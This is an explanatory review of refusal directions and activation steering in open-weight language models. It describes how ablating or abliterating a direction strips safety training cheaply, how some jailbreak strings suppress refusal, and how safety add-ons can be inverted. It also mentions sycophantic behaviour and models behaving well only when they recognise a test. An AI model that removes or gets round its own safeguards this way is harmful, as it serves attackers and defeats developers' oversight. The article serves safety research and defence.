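# Easy controllability of open-weight models as a safety asset and an attack surface

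## What is easy controllability, and whose control does it give?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most widely used open-weight language models are chat models, which their developers have trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Researchers have found that refusal, like several other behaviours, depends heavily on a single direction in the model's internal state, and that a small mathematical operation along that direction makes the behaviour stronger or weaker. Easy controllability means that such a change is quick, takes little compute and needs no retraining. This control is equally available to people who want to correct a model and people who want to remove its safeguards.

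Easy controllability can help strengthen a model's refusals after further training has weakened them. Companies often deploy a version of a public chat model that somebody else has trained further, and this training can weaken refusals even where nobody intended it. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) computed a "safety direction" from the original chat model in Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B family and stored it as a small add-on to the weights. They applied it to eight related models, seven of them public derivatives and one the raw model from before chat training. Averaged over five test suites, the add-on reduced the share of harmful requests the eight models answered from about 49% to about 41%, below the original chat model's 44%. Finding the direction took one to two minutes on a single graphics processor.

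The size of that gain is uncertain. Three AI judges decided whether each answer was harmful, and all three agreed on only 22% of answers across the study. Relying on a single judge could turn the measured gain into a loss. On derivatives of a larger Llama model, the gain shrank to 1.3 percentage points. Still, a patch that takes minutes to compute and can be removed is attractive to a company that cannot afford to redo a model's safety training.

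Reversing the sign of the same add-on makes the model refuse less. Han and Takahashi list this among the ways their work could do harm if somebody obtained the direction, but they did not measure the inverted version. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already shown both effects in 13 open chat models. Adding a direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives the same warning about another way of finding directions. Han and Takahashi propose to release their directions in stages, after a review for misuse. This would probably delay misuse only briefly, because the original model is public and computing a direction takes so little time.

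### Weights, activations and the steering formula

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it does this computation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers in the computation, and they change with each input.

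For each token, the model starts with a vector, an ordered list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another, a small feed-forward network, processes each token's vector on its own. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that researchers speak of a "residual stream" because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes this stream as the shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. This matters for steering because anything a person adds to the stream at one layer reaches all later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

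A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, answering with a short apology or explanation instead. The refusal direction is the average of the model's activations over many harmful requests minus their average over many harmless ones.

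Steering along a direction follows a short formula:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the activation for one token at a chosen layer. The steering vector v is a list of numbers of the same length that represents the behaviour being steered. The coefficient a is a single number that sets the strength of the steering. The model then uses h' in place of h. A positive coefficient strengthens the behaviour, a negative one weakens it, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

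Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with h = (2, 3) and v = (0, 1). Setting a to 2 gives (2, 5), and setting it to −2 gives (2, 1). The first number, which stands for everything else the model represents at that point, does not change. Directional ablation is a closely related operation that sets the value of a separately for each activation so that nothing remains along v. In this example, a would be −3 and the result would be (2, 0).

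A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis that models encode concepts as directions in their activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) relies only on a weaker version, in which the structure is approximately linear and stable enough for interventions to work. It also warns that directions for different concepts overlap, so changing one behaviour can change others.

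### Four ways to change what a model does

Steering is one of four ways to change a finished model's behaviour. The four differ in cost and in the access they require, and the difference in access matters more.

| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | Typical cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | Ordinary use | Almost nothing | As long as the text stays in the conversation |
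| Steering activations | The model's internal state while it runs | The running model's activations | A modest set of examples, then one addition per token | Until the operator switches it off |
| Editing weights | The weights, by direct calculation | The weights | Minutes of computing in Han and Takahashi's case | For good in that copy, unless the edit is a detachable add-on |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, by further training | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | From a few hundred dollars or less to very large sums | As for editing weights |

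Prompting is the weakest form of control, because its results change with the phrasing and the order of examples. Steering needs no gradient computation, the step that makes training expensive (*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, 2026). It also usually needs less data than fine-tuning (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). Fine-tuning gives the most control and can still be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early result in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing.

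Ostermann and colleagues suggest choosing a method by the kind of change one wants. Training suits permanent changes that should hold across all inputs, prompting suits quick experiments, and steering suits changes that are temporary or depend on the situation. They based their ratings on earlier studies and did not run a new test comparing the methods directly, so the ratings are a guide to typical strengths rather than a ranking.

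Steering and changing weights are less distinct than the table suggests. Many layers contain a bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds to its output whatever the input. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that adding a·v to an activation amounts to changing this bias, while fine-tuning changes both the bias and the matrices that multiply the input. Anyone with a useful steering vector can therefore write it into the model and share the altered copy. Han and Takahashi's add-on is a similar edit, but to the matrices. It amplifies whatever a layer already outputs along the safety direction, whereas plain steering adds the same amount every time.

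For a model that runs on someone's own computer, the last three rows of the table all require a copy of the weights. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) plays down the danger of steering attacks for this reason, since an attacker who can reach the activations could fine-tune the safeguards away anyway. This is a sound reason to worry less about steering in particular, but it is also a reason to worry more about open weights.

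### What changes when the weights are public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ranks the ways developers release models by how open they are. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models at all. They can use others through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests to the provider's servers), and some of these also let customers fine-tune. Open-weight models have downloadable weights, and developers of fully open models also publish the training code and data. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight.

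Publishing the weights has benefits, and several of them are forms of control. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep patient data there. Speakers of a small language can adapt it. Outside researchers can look at activations, find flaws and test repairs, which they can hardly do through a chat window. Han and Takahashi's patch would not exist if Meta had kept its weights private.

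The same freedom also has drawbacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer gives up by releasing weights. Providers of closed models can filter the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can publish such filters alongside open weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them off. Safeguards inside the model are vulnerable to tampering, which means any change to weights or activations that undoes them, whether deliberate or accidental. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

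Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a closed model available through ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies on private machines keep working. If the developer publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it. Because people can run their own copies, no one can monitor use centrally, cut off an abusive customer or say with much confidence what people do with the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the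 misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and cannot be reversed.

### Authorised and unauthorised control

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) distinguishes authorised steerability, which is how reliably a model's builders and intended operators can bring about the behaviour they want, from unauthorised steerability, which is how reliably attackers can bring about behaviour the builders have ruled out. Safety requires high authorised steerability, so that an operator can make a model stop or refuse, while security requires low unauthorised steerability. Hoscilowicz calls this conflict a safety–security dilemma. It is sharpest for open weights, because h' = h + a·v works the same way whoever chooses a. The paper's own experiment steered models with prompts alone.

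A provider that keeps the weights can keep authorised steerability high and unauthorised steerability low by controlling access. Its engineers can use all four methods, while outsiders can only prompt the model and perhaps fine-tune it under the provider's supervision. According to Hoscilowicz, this is the only widely deployed way to achieve both. The protection is incomplete because outsiders can still get round safeguards with clever prompts, and outside auditors depend on whatever access the provider grants.

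Once the weights are out, any separation has to come from the model itself, which should ideally be both correctable and tamper-resistant. Correctability is how easily a legitimate party can change a model's behaviour after training. For an open-weight model, this depends on the party. A company that runs its own copy can correct it in minutes, but the original developer, who may know the model best, cannot correct copies already in other hands. Tamper resistance is how much effort or loss of capability it takes to undo a safeguard by tampering. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make tampering burdensome enough to deter most attackers.

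How much an attacker gains also depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. If the model already has the relevant knowledge but refuses to share it, a small push along one direction is enough to bring that knowledge out. Adding a missing capability is harder. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and a single direction can add little of, say, a working knowledge of virology that the model never learned. Fine-tuning can teach new skills, but the attacker needs suitable data, and the effort grows with how much the model lacks.

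Han and Takahashi's measurements illustrate the difference, but they aren't a test of it because the researchers did not design the safety direction to restore ability. Compared with the original chat model, their eight small Llama relatives had lost 4.9 points on safety and 9.5 points on general knowledge and reasoning. The direction more than made up the safety loss but recovered none of the general loss. The second result is weak evidence, because these models are so small that even the original scores only 16.9 out of 100 on the general tests. With the larger Llama derivatives, though, the direction recovered only 1.6 of the 13.4 points lost on those tests, and with derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, it lowered scores by another 2.5 points.

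## How can removing one direction stop a model from refusing?

A chat model can refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones only because its activations differ between the two. In ordinary chat models, the part of this difference that triggers refusal lies largely along a single direction. Removing that direction leaves later layers with little information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so the model answers both. Researchers have replicated this result many times, but they disagree about how many such directions there are and what they represent. Results are more mixed for reasoning models and recent releases.

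### Estimating the direction and removing it

Researchers usually estimate the refusal direction by taking the average activation on harmful requests and subtracting the average on harmless ones, a method called difference in means. They record every activation at the same layer and token position. Requests differ in topic, length and wording, but most of those differences cancel out over many requests, leaving whatever consistently separates the two sets.

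Suppose each activation has three numbers, the harmful average is (4, 5, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a unit vector (a vector of length 1) that points the same way.

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation h that lies along r:

h' = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in r and h. It measures how far h extends along r. For h = (2, 1, 0), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. Multiplying r by 2 gives (1.2, 1.6, 0), and subtracting this from h leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6, 0). The dot product of r and h' is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so h' has no component along r.

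Ablation affects refusal because it removes the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations. The harmful average has a component of 6.4 along r and the harmless one 1.4, and applying the formula turns both into (0.16, −0.12, 1). The averages end up equal because ablation subtracts a different amount from each activation. Subtracting a fixed steering vector would have moved both by the same amount and kept the gap between them. Individual requests still differ in other ways, and only experiments can show whether a model uses those differences to keep refusing.

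Anyone who holds the weights can make the same change permanent by editing them. The residual stream is a running sum of the token's starting vector and the layers' outputs, so if none of these has a component along r, the sum has none either. Weight matrices produce these vectors, so it is enough to edit the matrices to remove the r component from everything they can produce. The model then never writes anything along r, whatever the input, without any intervention while it runs. Arditi and colleagues show that this edit gives exactly the same result as ablating r from every activation.

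### The original experiments

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each layer and token position gives its own difference in means, so every model had many candidate directions. For each model, they kept the direction that best switched refusal on and off in a separate set of requests while changing other behaviour little. They describe the result as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to find the best direction.

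They then tested whether the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. To test necessity, they ablated it at every layer and token while the models answered 100 harmful requests. The unedited models refused nearly all of them, while the ablated models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers instead. They measured refusal by searching for typical refusal phrases, and safety by having another AI model judge each answer. To test sufficiency, they added the direction at one layer while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

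"Necessary" is slightly too strong. The ablation test shows that refusal mostly fails without this direction, but it doesn't rule out other directions whose removal would have the same effect.

On a separate benchmark of 159 harmful requests, the permanent edit had an attack success rate of 78% to 84% on three Qwen models. On three Llama 2 models, the rate was 4% to 23% with the developer's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and 61% to 80% without it. Anyone who runs the weights can leave the prompt out, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for an open-weight model. The edit cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and required no examples of harmful answers.

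The edit had little effect on general ability. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. In all but two of the 13 models, every change in the main tests was small enough to be due to chance. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

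A smaller experiment indicates that unedited models use the direction too. Some nonsensical-looking strings, added to the end of a harmful request, make a chat model answer it. In a small Qwen model, one such string reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while a random string of the same length did not. The parts of the attention mechanism that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. The experiment tested one string on one model, so it shows only that some prompt attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction.

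### One direction or several?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found other directions that control refusal. They searched for them using optimisation instead of averaging activations. The search required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. Ablating these directions stopped refusals about as well as ablating the difference in means, and subtracting them worked better on average. The resulting drop in TruthfulQA score was also 40% smaller on average.

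The search also found whole regions of such directions, called concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions, with no negative weights, and each of these combinations should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As dimensions were added, more of the directions sampled from a cone had little effect, especially in small models. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, the cones' performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions.

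Perpendicular directions can still be part of the same mechanism. If r and v are perpendicular, ablating v leaves r·h unchanged at that point in the model. But later layers compute new outputs from the altered activation, and these outputs can contain less of r than before. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a direction perpendicular to the difference in means also weakened the difference in means in later layers, and vice versa. They therefore looked for directions where ablating one does not change how strongly the other appears at any layer.

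The researchers found several independent directions. Each clearly affected refusal, though those found later had weaker effects. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, the attack success rate rose with each direction added to the set being ablated, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from ablating the original direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, although it comes from a single small model. The searches also all used the same target answers, which the researchers had generated with the difference-in-means direction, so the searches may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

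A model also refuses for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concerned safety, such as crime or hate speech, while others covered requests that were incomplete, that the model could not carry out, or that treated it as human. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the Gemma model, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

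Joad and colleagues found that steering with these distinct directions had much the same effect. They tested three models on 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. Without steering, each model refused half of each group. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Most directions had similar effects in the other two models, but the one for incomplete requests was much weaker. Strong steering makes a model refuse almost everything, so differences between the directions would be hard to see. But the two refusal rates also rose together under weaker steering, so steering made the models refuse more without making them better at telling which requests to refuse.

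The choice of direction did change how the model refused. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it was not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Directions from safety categories produced replies about harm or the law.

### How a behaviour with many dimensions can have one switch

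These findings are compatible if many signals feed into one decision. Suppose a later layer makes the model refuse whenever the first two numbers of an activation add up to more than 2.5. The activation from the earlier example, (2, 1, 0), adds up to 3, so the model refuses. Ablating (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), which adds up to 0.2, so the model answers. Ablating (1, 0, 0) instead leaves (0, 1, 0), and ablating (0, 1, 0) leaves (2, 0, 0). These add up to 1 and 2, both below 2.5, so either ablation is also enough to stop the refusal.

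In this example, removing either of two perpendicular directions, or any positive mixture of them, stops the model from refusing. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though the decision depends only on one sum. Adding any direction that raises the sum makes the model refuse more. So refusal can occupy more dimensions than someone has to control. Removing a direction works if the direction is present in the activations for harmful requests and affects later computation enough to change the decision.

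Joad and colleagues found signs of a shared decision like this. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active across all the categories of refusal. A larger number appeared in only one or a few categories and seemed to correspond to particular topics or styles. The refusal-related features largely reconstructed the category directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.85 and 0.97. Steering with the top ten features for a category again increased refusal generally, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

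Ablation was less uniform than steering. Removing the direction for safety refusals stopped most refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible and humanising requests. In another test, on a pool of refused requests, removing a safety direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers across models, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 70% to 87% into answers. The two results for the safety direction are hard to reconcile, and they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the requests used for the test. The mixed direction is also a single direction, and it worked across categories in all three models, so the choice of requests that go into the averages seems to matter more than the number of directions removed.

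Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how many directions are needed to control refusal in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They used one, two, three or five directions at a time in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, looking for the point at which adding another brought no further improvement. One direction was enough both to induce and to suppress refusal, but only for refusals that come from safety training. Different ways of calculating that direction produced distinct directions that worked about equally well.

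Wang and colleagues then studied models instructed to refuse everything, including harmless questions about physics. Even with five directions, they could not reliably control these refusals, and ablating three or more began to make the Qwen model's answers incoherent. A single direction therefore doesn't control every kind of refusal, though it does seem to control the kind that safety training creates, at least in these two small models. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found show that this direction is not the whole mechanism, but an attacker doesn't need to disable the whole mechanism to get a model to answer harmful requests.

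### Recognising harm and declining to answer

Arditi and colleagues noted that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" as much as for refusal, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in being refused. If it stands for harm, removing it may weaken the model's ability to recognize harm as well as its tendency to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few markers that the chat format adds after the request.

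The informative cases were the model's mistakes, when it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests resembled one another whether or not the model went on to refuse. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse, so those for a harmful request it was about to answer resembled those for an ordinary harmless one. The model seems to represent whether a request is harmful before it represents whether to refuse.

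To check that the two signals do different things, Zhao and colleagues asked the model, after each harmless request, whether the request could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along a harmfulness direction, computed at the end of the request, changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers conclude that the refusal direction triggers refusal without changing the model's assessment of the request.

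The harmfulness half of this experiment is more convincing than the other half, where a direction that merely favours negative replies could produce "No" whatever the model represents about harm. When a reader raised a related point on the forum LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues replied that they use "refusal direction" as a functional name for something that may only elicit refusal words. They also report that harmfulness directions vary between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This consistency would help explain why removing one direction affects refusals on so many subjects.

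An edited model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged even after fine-tuning taught a model to accept harmful requests, and they used the signal to build a detector. The detector correctly classified 75% of requests that use persuasion to get past a Qwen2 model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for a separate safety model. A company can run the detector on its own copy of a model, but someone who has removed the refusals on purpose has no reason to. Later work, including *HARC* (2026), tries to tie the harmfulness and refusal signals together during training.

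### Reasoning models

In a chat model that does not write out its reasoning, whether to refuse has to be settled early, because the first words of the response already begin an answer or a refusal. This is one reason the activations at the end of the prompt matter so much for refusal. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often many sentences long, and the decision to refuse could form at any point in it.

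In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Three had learned to reason by imitating the output of a larger model, a method called distillation. OpenAI trained the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, by reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety rules before answering. For each of 1,946 requests, the researchers generated five chains of thought, and for each chain five final answers. In all four models, answers that followed the same chain agreed with one another much more than answers to the same request in general. We would expect no such difference if the models settled whether to refuse before they began to reason.

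The researchers then looked at requests for which different chains led to different outcomes. They cut each chain off after successive sentences and had the model continue from there. In a distilled Llama model, the first sentence often fixed the outcome. One opening could lead to refusal in all 15 continuations, while another with almost the same meaning led to a harmful answer in nearly all of them. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome emerged more gradually. The two models differ in both size and training, so the comparison does not show which caused the difference.

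Ablating a refusal direction still made all four models answer harmful requests more often. But Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it worked less reliably than in earlier chat models and did more damage to performance. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, while Arditi and colleagues had measured losses of mostly a point or less. A direction averaged over the prompt or a long chain of thought probably captures other parts of the reasoning process along with refusal, so removing it damages both.

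This may reflect the limits of the method more than the limits of what an attacker could achieve. The researchers tried two versions of the difference in means and did not apply the optimisation that Wollschläger and colleagues used to reduce side effects. They also scored unfinished answers as zero, so a model that rambled on after the edit counted as not complying. Their models were small, and three of the four were distilled, which the researchers warn may make refusals unusually shallow.

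### Are newer models harder to edit?

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Practitioners have since reported that removing the direction from the weights, known as abliteration, works less well on the latest releases. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this on five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release. Four pairs came from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with models of 22 to 32 billion parameters. The fifth was a pair of smaller Qwen models.

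Young edited every model with three direction-based methods (four for the small pair) and one broader method that adjusts the weights without assuming a direction. Each method had the same search budget and the same limit on how much it could change the model's replies to harmless prompts. An automatic judge then counted each edited model's refusals on 972 harmful requests that were not used to choose the edits. For each pair, the table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points.

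| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based removal (average) | After the broader edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based removal, the newer releases refused between 1 point less and 37 points more than their predecessors. Part of this difference existed before the edit. The newer Mistral model, for example, initially refused 18 points more than the older one but about as much after the edit, so the edit removed more refusal from the newer model.

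The OLMo pair is the clearest case of increased resistance. Both unedited models refused about 84% of the requests. Direction-based removal lowered the refusal rate to an average of 21% in the older model but only 58% in the newer one. The broader edit lowered it to 13% in the older model and 11% in the newer one, so the newer model was harder to change by removing a direction but not by the broader edit.

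Chance could explain many of the other differences. The search for an edit involves random choices, and when Young repeated it on the small Qwen models, the share of refusals changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and in one case by 25. Young ran the search only once per method on each larger model, so he used the variation in the small models to estimate theirs, under two assumptions about how variation depends on the level of refusal. Only the OLMo increase after direction-based removal was larger than the estimated variation under both assumptions.

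The choice of requests mattered too. The Gemma increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On these, the newer model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one after direction-based removal, but on the 772 requests from public collections it kept 7 points less. Removing the plain difference in means failed on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89% of requests before the edit and 90% after. Somebody who tried only that method would have thought the model secure, but the broader edit cut its refusals to less than 1%.

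Some of the resistance may come from the models' architecture rather than their safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output, number by number, before adding it to the residual stream. This can bring back part of a direction that an edit has removed from the weights. In the earlier example, ablation left (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has no component along r, but doubling the second number gives (0.8, −1.2, 0), which has one. When Young corrected one of the methods to account for this rescaling, refusal fell by a further 3 to 20 points in the four models, and by more in the newer model of each pair. But the correction also lowered Gemma-4-31B's scores on tests of ability by an average of 21 points, and it didn't remove the difference between the OLMo models.

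The fixed search budget makes the comparison fair, but the remaining refusal rates don't show how often the models would refuse a determined attacker. Young also tested eight edited versions of the same models published by other people, and four of them refused less than the study's best version. One edited copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of requests, compared with 14% for Young's best, and one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Their average scores on ability tests were within a point of the originals. So a different method or a longer search removed nearly all refusals even from the newer OLMo model, the study's clearest example of resistance.

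An automatic judge produced the refusal counts, and nobody checked its labels by hand on the edited models. The judge's developer also makes the OLMo models and trained both of them on prompts from the judge's training data, which could affect how the judge labels their answers. A second judge from another company gave a similar OLMo increase, of 32 points instead of 37. Counting typical refusal phrases gave results that differed from the first judge's by an average of 7 points per edited model, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Young also switched off written reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the newer models would behave when they reason before answering.

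These results give little support to the idea that open-weight models are steadily becoming harder to edit, but they do show that one method can fail on a particular release. A separate question is how far developers can cause such failures deliberately by training a model to hide or spread its refusal direction.

### Answering a request and answering it competently

A low refusal rate does not show that a model gives useful help, because a reply can avoid every sign of refusal and still be vague, wrong or harmless. In the four larger pairs that Young tested, a separate classifier judged that about 25% of the edited models' non-refusals were not harmful. Across all five pairs, the length limit cut off about two thirds of the non-refusals. The study of reasoning models used somewhat stricter scoring that considered how specific and convincing an answer was, though a convincing answer to a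 technical question can still be wrong.

Checking correctness requires tasks with known solutions, and Young cites three studies that used them. In one, removing a single direction made a model comply with 47% of unsafe requests, up from 10%, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their success rate depended on their size. In the third, researchers trained models to refuse to discuss harmless subjects, so that they could grade the answers the models gave after a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by as much as 92%.

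That last figure comes from jailbreaks and does not apply to directional ablation, which usually does much less damage. Across the models that Young edited for the main comparison, the average change in ability ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. An edited model therefore keeps most of its original skill. A weak model may give fluent instructions that do not work, while a strong model with the same attack success rate is more likely to give instructions that do.

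## What does linear steering do for safety?

Researchers have used steering to make models resist attacks, to correct unwanted character traits and to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. They also monitor what a model is doing by reading the directions used for steering. The gains in experiments can be large, but they often shrink under conditions different from those in which the researchers set up the steering.

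### Adding refusal only where it is needed

Adding the refusal direction to every activation defeats most jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. But the model then refuses many harmless requests as well. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the fixed steering vector with one that depends on the request:

h' = h + a·Δh

Here Δ is a matrix that turns the activation h into another vector. Sheng and colleagues choose it so that Δh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones.

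The method leaves harmless requests alone by using the null space of their activations, which is the set of directions along which those activations have no component. If Δ responds only to these directions, it outputs zero for a harmless request. For example, suppose the third number of an activation is always 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones, and Δ outputs r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) multiplied by a quarter of that third number. With a = 1, a harmless activation of (2, 1, 0) stays the same, while a harmful one of (2, 1, 4) becomes (2.6, 1.8, 4).

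Within this constraint, a formula gives the matrix whose output on harmful requests is close to r, so the method needs no gradient training. Real harmless activations vary a little in almost every direction, and the method treats the smallest variations as zero. The steering on harmless requests is therefore very small, but not exactly zero.

Sheng and colleagues tested three models on 100 harmful questions, each rewritten with seven existing kinds of jailbreak. The defence rate is the share of attacks that failed, as judged by another AI model. The usefulness score averages results on four tests: harmless questions that sound harmful, general instructions and two sets of mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

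| Model | Defence: unsteered | Defence: r added everywhere | Defence: AlphaSteer | Usefulness: unsteered | Usefulness: r added everywhere | Usefulness: AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

Adding the refusal direction unconditionally stopped nearly every attack but left the Gemma model almost useless. AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many attacks and reduced usefulness by at most 1.7 points. An earlier method, which adds the refusal direction only when an activation crosses a threshold, misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests, and all three models scored zero on both mathematics tests.

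Despite its higher averages, AlphaSteer stopped only 63% of one kind of attack on the Llama model. All seven kinds of attack predate the method, so the results don't show how well it would work against prompts designed to make harmful activations resemble harmless ones. Sheng and colleagues have not established whether it works on larger models or reasoning models. They also acknowledge that, as with Han and Takahashi's add-on, reversing the sign would make the model easier to attack.

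### Correcting character traits

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to control traits such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and hallucination (stating invented facts). The model answers the same questions twice, once when instructed to show the trait and once when instructed to avoid it. The persona vector is the model's mean activation over the first set of answers minus its mean activation over the second. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure can run automatically from a plain-language description of the trait.

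Not every trait responds to steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) computed steering vectors for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classed a trait as natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if steering brought it out, and intractable otherwise. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B. In gpt-oss-20b, only seven were steerable, while seven were natural and four intractable. gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples of the remaining trait, "evil", but a vector from a further-trained copy still worked. Steering two traits at once sometimes weakened both.

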